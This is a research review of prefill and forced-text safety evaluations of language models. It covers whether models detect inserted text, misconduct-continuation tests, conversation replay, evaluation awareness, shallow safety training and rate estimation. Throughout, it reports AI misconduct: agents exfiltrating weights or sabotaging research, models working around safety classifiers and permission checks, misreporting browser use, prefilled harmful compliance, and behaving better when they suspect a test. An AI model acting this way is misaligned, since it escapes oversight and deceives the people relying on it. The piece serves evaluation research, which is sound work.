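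In a separate test, the researchers told the models how one step had been changed and asked them to identify it. The models found an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5 to 89.5 percent of cases, but found paraphrases and deletions in only a few percent. When the inserted step was instead on topic but did not follow from the previous one, detection during reasoning fell well below chance.

### Prefills that contradict a model's preferences

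*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed tests so far, including some on proprietary models. The tests needed forced text that a model had no other reason to reject, because a model that disowns a forced plan to seize power may be reacting to the plan rather than to the forcing.

They therefore used harmless choices, such as between indie games and blockbuster games. GPT-5 wrote the questions, and the set contained 1,527 after the researchers removed duplicates and added more. Each model answered seven rephrasings of every question, and the researchers kept only the questions where it made the same choice all seven times, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. Eight models accepted prefills and had enough stable preferences for the experiment.

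The researchers used three kinds of prefill:

- thinking: a passage of reasoning that leans toward one option and breaks off mid-sentence
- direct: roughly the first 25 words of an answer, also cut off mid-sentence
- past turn: a complete earlier answer, after which the user asks for a final choice

For proprietary models whose hidden reasoning cannot be prefilled, the thinking prefill went into a visible reasoning section at the start of the answer. Each prefill contained an argument for or against the model's usual choice.

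After the model responded, the researchers asked whether anyone had inserted any of its earlier content. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. The researchers measured resistance by having GPT-5 judge whether the model's final choice differed from the one in the prefill. The table shows the results for Opus 4.5 when the prefill contained an argument against the model's usual choice.

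| Prefill | Reported | Reported, but followed anyway | Resisted, but not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | about 35% | 11% | 25% |
| Direct | about 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Past turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus never disowned its own untouched text, so in this test disowning an answer was strong evidence of a prefill. Accepting an answer as its own was much weaker evidence that there was no prefill. If half of all answers contain a prefill and the model disowns 35 percent of those, 39 percent of the answers it accepts still contain one.

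The study's main score, balanced accuracy, can hide this difference because it averages how often the model reports a prefill and how often it claims its own text. Opus missed nearly two-thirds of the thinking prefills but still scored 67.6 percent because it claimed all of its own text.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied writing up to 4 percent of its own text, and Gemini 3 Flash up to 7.9 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 almost never reported a prefill. Across models and conditions, detection and resistance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08.

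The wording of the responses shows how a model can resist a prefill without detecting it. Of 596 responses in which Opus resisted, 63 percent changed course with a phrase such as "actually" or "on reflection", and 40 percent did not acknowledge the prefill. Some explicitly corrected the earlier text but treated it as Opus's own. In one, Opus switched from an open-plan office to a private nook and explained that its first answer had leaned toward "what sounds good socially".

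### What models react to

Style and content affect detection and resistance differently. Wang and colleagues had four other models rephrase each prefill, changing its style but not its argument. This multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5, but did not affect detection by Gemini 3 Flash. A factor of 4.7 would raise a detection rate of 20 percent to 54 percent. Rephrasing had essentially no consistent effect on resistance.

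Resistance depended mainly on whether the prefill argued against the model's usual choice, which multiplied the odds of resistance by 6.5 to 32. Much of this effect follows from the definition of resistance, since a model can resist a prefill that supports its usual choice only by abandoning that choice. In a further, more informative test, Opus resisted more often when its original preference had been more consistent, but its detection rate hardly changed.

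Models detected far fewer prefills when the prefills imitated their style. When the model writing the prefills was given five of Opus's answers as examples, Opus's detection rate fell to 6 percent for thinking prefills and to zero for the other kinds. Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 89 to 4 percent for thinking prefills. Resistance also fell, but by less.

Extreme styles sometimes had the opposite effect. Opus reported 93 percent of prefills in pirate dialect, and Gemma 3 27B reported 96 percent of prefills in a babyish internet style, though it had almost never reported ordinary ones. But Gemma reported only 1 percent of prefills written entirely in capitals, and Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 missed more than 90 percent of prefills in every style.

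Objectionable content mostly increased resistance. The researchers repeated the experiment with 331 questions about ethics and matters such as seeking power. Opus's resistance to thinking prefills rose from 49 to 87 percent, while its balanced accuracy fell from 67 to 53 percent, close to chance. Opus tended to call the question loaded or say it had been overthinking.

A model's stated reasons for reporting a prefill may not be the real ones. When Opus explained why it had disowned an answer with a thinking prefill, it nearly always cited an unusual structure, mainly the visible reasoning section. But in the published examples, its untouched answers also contain such a section and it did not disown them, so the section alone is unlikely to explain its verdicts.

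### How the question changes the answer

The standard question mentioned prefill attacks and required an immediate answer. Wang and colleagues tried three other versions on Opus 4.5. In this test, when thinking prefills opposed the model's preference, balanced accuracy was 72 percent with the standard question, 96 percent when Opus could reason before answering, and 86 percent when the question explained how prefills work and listed signs to look for. Asking only whether Opus had written every word lowered the score in every condition.

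A warning at the start of the conversation raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. It also made Opus more likely to abandon its own earlier choice when its past turns had not been changed, from 1 percent of cases to 12 percent.

Opus reached the higher rates after someone had suggested that its text might be forced and, in one version, explained what to look for. Those rates are therefore weaker evidence of whether it would suspect a prefill in an ordinary conversation.

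In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) prefilled the responses of ten open models so that they began by complying with harmful requests. They then asked each model, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?", a question taken from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Where the prefill had changed whether the model refused, models said they had intended the response in 25.3 percent of cases on average. Qwen3-14B said it had intended 12.7 percent of its prefilled responses and about 87 percent of its normal ones, the largest difference of any model.

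But when Nguyen and colleagues asked the same model whether anyone had tampered with its response, it nearly always answered no, with or without a prefill. Two other Qwen models did the same. A model can therefore disown a response without attributing it to anyone else. The stated reasons for disowning responses mostly concerned safety and refusal, which suggests that the models were often judging the content rather than its origin.

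Cetoli also warns that models tend to answer "yes" when asked whether their text was changed. If a model reports tampering in 90 percent of edited texts and 85 percent of unedited ones, its detection rate looks high but its balanced accuracy is only 52.5 percent. The Qwen models show the opposite bias. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate for the same question on similar, unedited text.

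### Transcripts of agents at work

Wang and colleagues also tested longer transcripts in which an AI agent uses tools. In one experiment, they took 500 synthetic transcripts of serious misconduct, such as copying a model's weights without permission or sabotaging research. They cut each one off before a harmful step and presented the earlier messages to a model as its own.

GPT-5.2 declined to continue the misconduct in about 94 percent of cases, compared with about 58 percent for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Most models acknowledged that the earlier actions were wrong in fewer than 10 percent of cases, though Opus 4.5 did so in about 48 percent.

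When the researchers asked who had written the earlier messages, Opus 4.5 denied writing them in 88 percent of cases. The experiment has no control, so the apparent large improvement over the preference test may not reflect better detection. A control would require similar misconduct by Opus itself, which is hard to obtain. Without one, the denials could reflect recognition of foreign text, unwillingness to admit misconduct, or a habit of disowning long transcripts.

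A model may habitually deny that work is its own, even when it is. In a test on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, Opus 4.6 denied producing most of its own successful work, as well as other models' work.

That test was one of three with controls. Six models produced harmless transcripts of programming, other agent tasks and ordinary chats, then judged which ones they had written. The table shows balanced accuracy on the programming transcripts for four wordings of the question.

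| Wording of the question | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the messages were inserted | 80% | 54% | 71% | 41% |
| Does not mention insertion | 54% | 53% | 77% | 42% |
| Asks for reasoning first | 52% | 78% | 81% | 55% |
| Explains prefills and lists signs | 77% | 86% | 67% | 58% |

No wording was best for every model, and results also depended on the kind of transcript. With the wording that gave Opus 4.5 its 80 percent on programming transcripts, it scored 52 percent on chats. With the same wording, GPT-5.2 scored 41 percent on programming transcripts and 74 percent on chats.

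One reason is that some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, claimed successful programming work as their own more often than failed work. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful solution written by Sonnet 4.5 and added, "I remember the whole thinking process."

This bias can resemble self-recognition. Suppose a model labels 80 percent of successful transcripts and 40 percent of failed ones as its own, regardless of who wrote them. If 70 percent of its own attempts and 40 percent of other models' attempts succeed, it labels 68 percent of its own transcripts and 56 percent of the others as its own. Its balanced accuracy is then 56 percent, although it can't recognize its own work. Comparing only successful transcripts would remove the effect.

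Hidden formatting can also reveal to a model that it did not write a message. When the evaluation software reloaded transcripts written by GPT-5.2, it could add tags that were in the model's input but not in the software's normal display. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that it had not written the messages. Keeping or removing them changed its attribution rate on chats by 24 percentage points. The rate on programming transcripts changed by 8.5 points in the opposite direction, but this could easily be chance because there were only 47 transcripts. Experimenters can find such tags by inspecting the exact text sent to the model.

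### Whether models raise the subject themselves

Wang and colleagues compared models on identical material by taking 198 existing conversations and replacing one assistant turn in each, usually with text from another model. They asked 14 models to rate how likely a given turn was to have come from a different source. Opus 4.6 had the highest AUC, 0.80, followed by three other Claude models. GPT-5.2 scored 0.66. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini scored below 0.5, which means they tended to rate the inserted turns as less suspicious than the originals.

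None of the tested models had taken part in the original conversations, so a high score shows that a model can spot a change of author, not that it can recognize its own writing. The low scores may reflect a preference for polished text, because some original turns were short and casual while the replacements were long and well organized.

The researchers also asked the models to pick out the foreign sentences, and the ranking was nearly reversed, with GPT-4o-mini among the best and Opus 4.6 among the worst. In the published examples the whole turn was foreign, so a model that listed every sentence would get a perfect score. GPT-4o-mini's high rank therefore doesn't show that it is especially good at locating edits.

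When the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, fewer than 1 percent of continuations from any model mentioned tampering. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, the researchers replaced a turn with an apology for not knowing a software tool called LangChain. When asked, Claude Sonnet 4 put the chance that the apology had been inserted at 100 percent, but when told only to continue, it ignored the apology and carried on with the original topic.

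If a model doesn't mention a change, that is therefore poor evidence that it didn't notice. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier account of this line of work by Africa, Souly and colleagues, also describes the ability to notice changes as inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous.

Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were exceptions and occasionally brought up changes to their output without being asked. In one case, after a forced turn in which Opus 4.5 boasted about committing fraud, the model replied that these were not things it would say.

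### Why the studies disagree

Differences between models explain part of the gap between the near-chance results and those of Opus 4.5. In the test with identical conversations, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0.52, Sonnet 4 scored 0.71 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.80. DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-coder almost never reported prefills about harmless preferences, so task difficulty is probably not the only reason other DeepSeek and Qwen models had weak results on edited reasoning.

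The kind of edit also affects whether models notice it. A prefill can conflict with what the model was about to generate, and experiments by Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that models compare forced text with internal states stored before it. Deleting a step from a chain of thought creates no such conflict, because every remaining word is the model's own. Chains of thought also contain repetition and abrupt changes of direction, which can make an edit look normal. No study has tested the same models on both kinds of edit with the same question, so how much each factor contributes is unknown.

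No one seems to have directly replicated these tests on models released since June 2026. One obstacle is that few recent hosted models accept prefills. Of those tested in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), only Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on newer models in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*. They placed the same text in an assistant, user or system message and asked 25 open models who had written it. Seven reliably named themselves as the author only when the text was in the assistant message. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered "you" (meaning the model) with a probability of 0.77 for the assistant message and at most 0.07 for the others. Two more models passed when the message answered a user's request instead of opening the conversation.

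These seven models all had an internal signal that distinguished assistant messages from other messages. Li and colleagues edited the signal in six of them, and each of the six then stopped claiming its own messages. Giving a user message the same signal made the models more likely to claim it as their own.

The test doesn't measure whether models detect forced text, because a model may not have written the assistant message it claims as its own. But it suggests why models often claim to have written prefills. A prefill sits in the assistant turn, so it should carry the same signal as text the model sampled, and the model needs some other clue to recognize that it didn't write the prefill. If a model can't tell an assistant message from a user message, its claim to have written a prefill is almost no evidence that it missed the change.

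## What safety tests with forced text can show about a model's own behaviour

Safety evaluators often need to know what a model does after something has already gone wrong, such as after it has begun to deceive a user. These states are usually too rare to wait for. Suppose a model reaches one of them once in 10,000 runs and then continues the misconduct 30 percent of the time. In a million ordinary runs, it would reach that state about 100 times and continue the misconduct about 30 times. An evaluator who forces the text leading up to that state would need only 100 runs to see about 30 cases.

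Those 100 runs measure only the 30 percent, not how often the model gets into the state by itself. Even the 30 percent may be wrong if the model reacts differently to text it did not write.

### Continuing a transcript that has already gone wrong

A misalignment-continuation test shows a model the start of an AI agent's serious misconduct as if the model had done it, and records whether the model continues. In the test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 nearly always stopped.

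That result is reassuring only if the model would also stop after its own misconduct. Wang and colleagues point out that a model may stop because it recognizes the earlier actions as someone else's. In that case, developers can't rule out that it would continue actions it recognized as its own.

In a natural run, whatever led the model to take the first harmful step is still in the prefix and may make the next one more likely. A forced transcript from another source may not contain reasons that would lead this particular model to act harmfully, in which case the test would make the model look safer than it is.

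Tests with forced text can also overstate a model's tendency to misbehave, because models have a lot of practice in continuing text they did not choose. Claude 3 Haiku often continued misconduct that the forced text had begun, but this doesn't show that it would ever start such misconduct itself.

Evaluators can give a model an opportunity for misconduct, without forcing any of its text, and measure how often it starts misconduct. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of this kind by the UK AI Security Institute. Four models, including GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, acted as research assistants inside an AI company and had chances to sabotage safety research. Another model played the users and made up the results of tool calls.

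The researchers found no sabotage, though two of the Claude models often openly refused to help. They caution that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught. The result is about whether a model takes the first step towards misconduct. A continuation test examines what happens after that step, so neither can replace the other.

These simulations involve some resampling, because the second model could roll the conversation back and try another approach if the tested model refused or remarked that it was in a test. If a model misbehaves in 5 percent of attempts and each conversation gets four independent attempts, the chance of misbehavior in at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. Souly and colleagues therefore report separate results for the last attempt, any attempt and the average over all attempts.

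Developers still run prefill tests on recent models. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on its safety and abilities, Anthropic says the model is slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6, although it improved on most other alignment measures. Outside researchers would find this hard to check, because Anthropic's public interface no longer accepts prefills for recent models.

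### Replaying real conversations

Production replay starts from conversations between people and an earlier model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe OpenAI's version in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message, and let the new model write the next reply. Any earlier assistant turns are forced text for the new model, but they are mostly ordinary answers rather than misconduct.

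The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. A grading model checked them for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as hateful content and lying about tools. The team finalized its forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but before any team member had looked at the outcomes.

Across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's collection of deliberately difficult prompts did so in only 7. OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card that error rates on those prompts do not represent average traffic.

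Replay did less well against a simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It was closer than that forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, and no better overall. Many rates had hardly changed between models, so the old rate was already a good guess.

The largest forecast error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. To test whether the older model's text caused such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue two sets of conversations, one with GPT-5.2 and one with GPT-5.4. The rates differed between the two sets by a factor of about 2.5 at most. The larger errors came mainly from differences between the test software and the real product.

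This comparison directly measures how much another model's text distorts a safety result, and the distortion is modest. But the two models are closely related and the conversations were mostly ordinary, so a transcript of serious misconduct from an unrelated model could have a much larger effect.

Replayed conversations also look much less like tests than conventional evaluations do. The researchers measured this with GPT-5.2 in three ways:

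| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Tests for scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model classified the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% |
| The reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% |
| The reasoning discussed how others would oversee or judge the output | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% |

In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. The table therefore shows that replay itself causes little suspicion, but it does not show whether a model would notice turns written by a different model.

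Replay is harder when a model acts as an agent, because its tool calls depend on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a judge that saw a real and a simulated ending side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, close to chance, when the simulator could use the original session, the code as it stood at the time, and records of other tool calls.

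Outside researchers can replay public conversations, such as those in WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data.

Replay can't reliably find very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a million replays. Even in an audit of about 700,000 real replies after GPT-5.4's release, the researchers could reliably find a new kind of misbehavior only if it occurred at least 2.9 times per 100,000 replies. The example at the start of this section occurred 3 times per 100,000, barely above that limit.

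### Adding and removing remarks about being tested

If a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, it may behave worse in real use. Experimenters measure the effect of this suspicion by adding remarks about testing to the model's chain of thought, or removing them, and comparing what the model does next.

In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that removing a model's awareness of evaluation increased covert harmful behavior and that adding it reduced such behavior. Hobbhahn also described an Anthropic experiment that steered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal states instead of editing its text. Suppressing signals for fake or suspicious content made the model mention testing less and misbehave more. Those signals may have other functions, so lost suspicion may not explain all of the change in behavior.

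Comparing runs that happen to contain such remarks with runs that don't is less reliable, because a model that recognizes a request as dangerous may be more likely both to mention testing and to refuse, even if the remark itself has no effect. Selecting runs that contain a token differs from forcing the token for the same reason.

*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* partly addresses this problem by comparing refusals only between runs on the same question. The effect varied a lot during training, and there was some sign that reinforcement learning increased it. Using the same question removes differences between prompts, but not differences in earlier reasoning, which can lead to both the remark and the refusal.

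Deleting a model's remark about being tested may also leave its suspicion in place. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add type hints, a kind of annotation, to Python code more often when the context looked like a test. They then resampled the reasoning until no detectable remark about testing remained. The models still used type hints more often in test-like contexts than in ordinary ones, with a gap of 7.0 percent for a Nemotron model and 65.3 percent for a smaller Qwen3.5 model. Because the researchers trained this behavior deliberately, the results show that such a gap can persist without remarks, but not how large it is in ordinary models.

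A related method forces text only to measure its probability. In *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, Aranguri forces the words "The user might be testing" at the end of each sentence in a chain of thought and multiplies the probabilities the model gives their tokens. The model does not continue from the forced words, so they can't influence its answer.

With the model Kimi K2.5, a single run scored this way separated test prompts from real ones with an AUC of 0.79. Counting remarks gave an AUC of only 0.75, even with 100 runs per prompt. Whether a particular run contained a remark explained 0.4 percent of the variation in its score, while whether its prompt ever produced one explained 24.9 percent. The tendency to suspect a test therefore seems to depend mostly on the prompt, which editing one run's reasoning doesn't change. Aranguri notes that the written remark could still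 be what changes the model's behavior.

The effect of the remark also depends on its content. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026), Qwen3-32B complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that the user was testing its limits. Inserting "this is a test" without saying what is being tested could therefore raise or lower compliance.

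*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports mixed results from research on whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. It also cites an experiment in which training on documents about how evaluations work made models score as safer, although the models never mentioned being tested. Editing a remark about being tested can show how that remark affects behaviour, but if deleting it changes nothing, the model may still be acting on a suspicion it has not written down.

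### How far safety training reaches into an answer

Forced openings can weaken refusals. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), by Qi, Panda and colleagues, offers an influential explanation. They compared chat models with their base versions, token by token, on harmful answers, and found that the next-token distributions differed most over the first few tokens and much less later on. Safety training had mainly taught the models to begin with a refusal.

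A test that forces a compliant opening can give a very different result from one that lets the model write its own. Suppose a base model opens its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 10 percent of the time and complies the other 90 percent. If it finishes a harmful answer after 90 percent of its compliant openings and never after a refusal, its overall rate of harmful answers is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. If training then raises the rate of opening refusals to 99 percent and changes nothing after the opening, the overall rate drops to 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.9 percent. With a forced compliant opening, the rate is 90 percent both before and after training.

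In this example, a prefill test shows that training did not change the later positions, but it greatly overstates how often the model gives harmful answers in normal use. The later positions still matter because the model occasionally begins to comply on its own and then has little to stop it from finishing.

Qi and colleagues proposed training models to recover from a bad start, using examples that began with part of a harmful answer and then turned into a refusal. This made the models they tested much more resistant to forced openings. If such training cut the 90 percent in the example to 5 percent, the natural rate would fall from 0.9 to 0.05 percent. A filter that checks every token during generation, like the one by Einbinder and colleagues, can also act late in an answer and does not depend on how far into the answer the safety training has an effect.

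Recovery training complicates later tests, however. The harmful beginnings in the training examples are usually off-policy for the model, like the prefills in a test. A model could learn to stop after similar text but remain less likely to stop after a harmful beginning of its own. To check this, evaluators would need harmful beginnings that the trained model wrote itself.

### From a test result to a rate in deployment

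To turn a test result into a rate of misconduct in deployment, evaluators multiply the frequency of each state by the rate of misconduct after it and add up the results:

P(misconduct) = Σ P(state) × P(misconduct | state).

The sum runs over all the states from which misconduct can follow, counted so that they do not overlap. A test with forced text supplies an estimate of the last factor for the states it covers. Using that estimate for deployment rests on four premises:

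1. The tested state can arise without forcing.
2. The forced text resembles the text that would lead the model there.
3. The model does not act differently because the text is foreign.
4. Evaluators know how often the state occurs.

Critics can object that a forced state may never occur in practice. If the model almost never writes the prefilled text itself, a high rate of misconduct after that text has almost no practical importance, because it contributes almost nothing to the model's ordinary behavior.

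The best reply is that ordinary testing cannot easily show that a state never occurs. If evaluators see no case in 100,000 runs, the true frequency could still be about 3 in 100,000, which would be 30,000 cases in a billion runs. Some worrying states also occur in real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broke permission checks to finish a user's task. Anthropic has since added scenarios modeled on real incidents to its alignment tests, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). These scenarios start from states that are known to be possible.

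Even if a model could reach a situation on its own, forcing it there with text it would be unlikely to write can give a poor picture of its own behaviour. Another model's transcript may differ in style, competence or reasons for misbehaving. The blackmail experiments in *Thought Branches* suggest that such differences matter, because sentences from outside changed the outcome much less than sentences the model might have written at that point. The main counterevidence is OpenAI's replay experiment, where using another model's text changed the measured rates only moderately. This result supports the premise that a model behaves much the same after another model's text as after its own, but only for related models in ordinary conversations, and the premise is still an assumption for serious misconduct.

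The objection that models can recognize foreign text is most damaging when the test result is good. Suppose the model that continues its own misconduct 30 percent of the time disowns 90 percent of forced transcripts, never continues those, and treats the rest as its own. The test then shows a rate of 3 percent. If misconduct starts in 1 of every 10,000 runs, the test result implies 0.3 continued cases per 100,000 runs, when the true figure is 3.

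In experiments by Wang and colleagues, recognizing a prefill and resisting it were almost unrelated. This makes a tenfold error in the safety tests less likely, but an average over harmless preferences is weak evidence about a particular test of misconduct. The bias could also go in the opposite direction if a model assumes that a transcript it didn't write is fiction and continues it accordingly.

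Finally, the frequency of a state is usually the least certain number in the calculation. Suppose evaluators examine 100,000 natural runs and find the state in 10 of them. The 95 percent interval for its frequency is about 4.8 to 18.4 per 100,000. If the misconduct rate in that state is exactly 30 percent, the overall estimate is between 1.4 and 5.5 cases per 100,000 runs. The misconduct rate adds less uncertainty. If it comes from 100 forced runs, its interval is about 21 to 39 percent, which by itself would put the overall estimate between 2.1 and 3.9 per 100,000.

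Evaluators who don't know how often models reach a state without forcing sometimes force two models into the same state and compare what they do next. This can rank the models in the wrong order. If model A continues misconduct 30 percent of the time but reaches the state unforced once in 10,000 runs, it produces 3 cases per 100,000 runs. If model B continues 10 percent of the time but reaches the state once in 1,000 runs, it produces 10 cases per 100,000.

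A rough upper limit is often enough, though. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the workarounds occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. If the monitoring caught every workaround, even a model that always went on to do something worse after one would do so by that route in fewer than 1 in 10,000 completions. If the monitoring missed some, the true limit could be higher.

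### Remedies and their limits

The most direct way to make forced text more natural is to have the model write it. An evaluator can sample many continuations and keep those that reach the desired state, but this takes about 1,000 attempts for a state with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Sampling in stages takes fewer attempts. Suppose the model must consider a shortcut, then decide to take it, then hide it, and that each step has a probability of 1 in 10 after the one before. The evaluator samples until the first step occurs, continues from that text until the second occurs, and does the same for the third. This takes about 30 attempts on average.

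Staged sampling also gives an estimate of the state's frequency, found by multiplying the success rates at each stage. In the example, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 gives 1 in 1,000. An evaluator needs many independent chains, because later stages may be much easier or harder after some first steps than after others. The method fails if the model almost never takes one of the steps, but that failure is evidence that the state is rare.

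If the model can't produce the text itself, the evaluator can at least match the model's style. In the tests on harmless preferences, this greatly reduced detection but had less effect on resistance. Matching the style therefore makes the third premise more plausible but does not supply the motive that a natural transcript would contain. Evaluators should also remove hidden formatting that reveals where the text came from.

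Untampered controls show what a denial means, because a model may also disown comparable transcripts that it did write.

For serious misconduct, evaluators may have no natural transcripts to use as controls. They could instead use milder misconduct that the model does commit, such as working around a broken permission check. The result might not carry over to serious cases, but it would separate the model's reluctance to admit misconduct from its recognition of text it didn't generate.

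Wang and colleagues recommend reporting detection and resistance separately. An invented set of 100 forced runs shows what a single figure can hide:

| Model's verdict on the transcript | Stopped | Continued the misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Disowned it | 70 | 5 |
| Accepted it as its own | 15 | 10 |

The overall rate of continuation is 15 percent, but among transcripts that the model accepted as its own, it is 10 of 25, or a much more worrying 40 percent. That may not be the natural rate either, because the model may have accepted the transcripts that were easiest to continue. A large difference between the two rates is a reason to repeat the test with more natural text. Evaluators should ask about authorship only after the model has continued, because a warning beforehand changes both detection and resistance.

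To address the last premise, an evaluator might weight each forced transcript by how likely the model is to write it. The raw probability is not useful here, because any long text is improbable. A normal 500-token answer with an average surprise of 0.3 nats per token has a total surprise of 150 nats, or a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁵.

When another model wrote the transcripts, each one should be weighted by P/Q, where P is its probability under the tested model and Q is its probability under the model that wrote it. These weights quickly become uneven as transcripts get longer. If their logarithms follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ, then *n* transcripts give about as much information as *n* × exp(−σ²) equally weighted ones. At a σ of 2 nats, 1,000 transcripts are equivalent to about 18. If each token adds independent variation of 0.3 nats, σ reaches 2 after only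 about 44 tokens. A few transcripts then dominate the result, so the method is practical only for short prefills or very similar models.

Weighting whole categories of conversation is easier. Suppose a model has access to passwords in 1 percent of real conversations, but the evaluator makes such conversations half of the test sample. Misconduct occurs in 0.2 percent of conversations with password access and 0.001 percent of the others. The unweighted rate in the sample is about 100 cases per 100,000 conversations. Weighted by real frequency, the rate is 0.01 × 0.002 + 0.99 × 0.00001, or about 3 per 100,000.

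Williams and colleagues suggest this approach for failures too rare to appear in a uniform sample. The developer's logs supply the weights, so the method works for situations that already occur in them. If a new model has abilities or tools that earlier models lacked, the logs may not include some of its riskiest states, and evaluators would have no frequencies to weight those states by.
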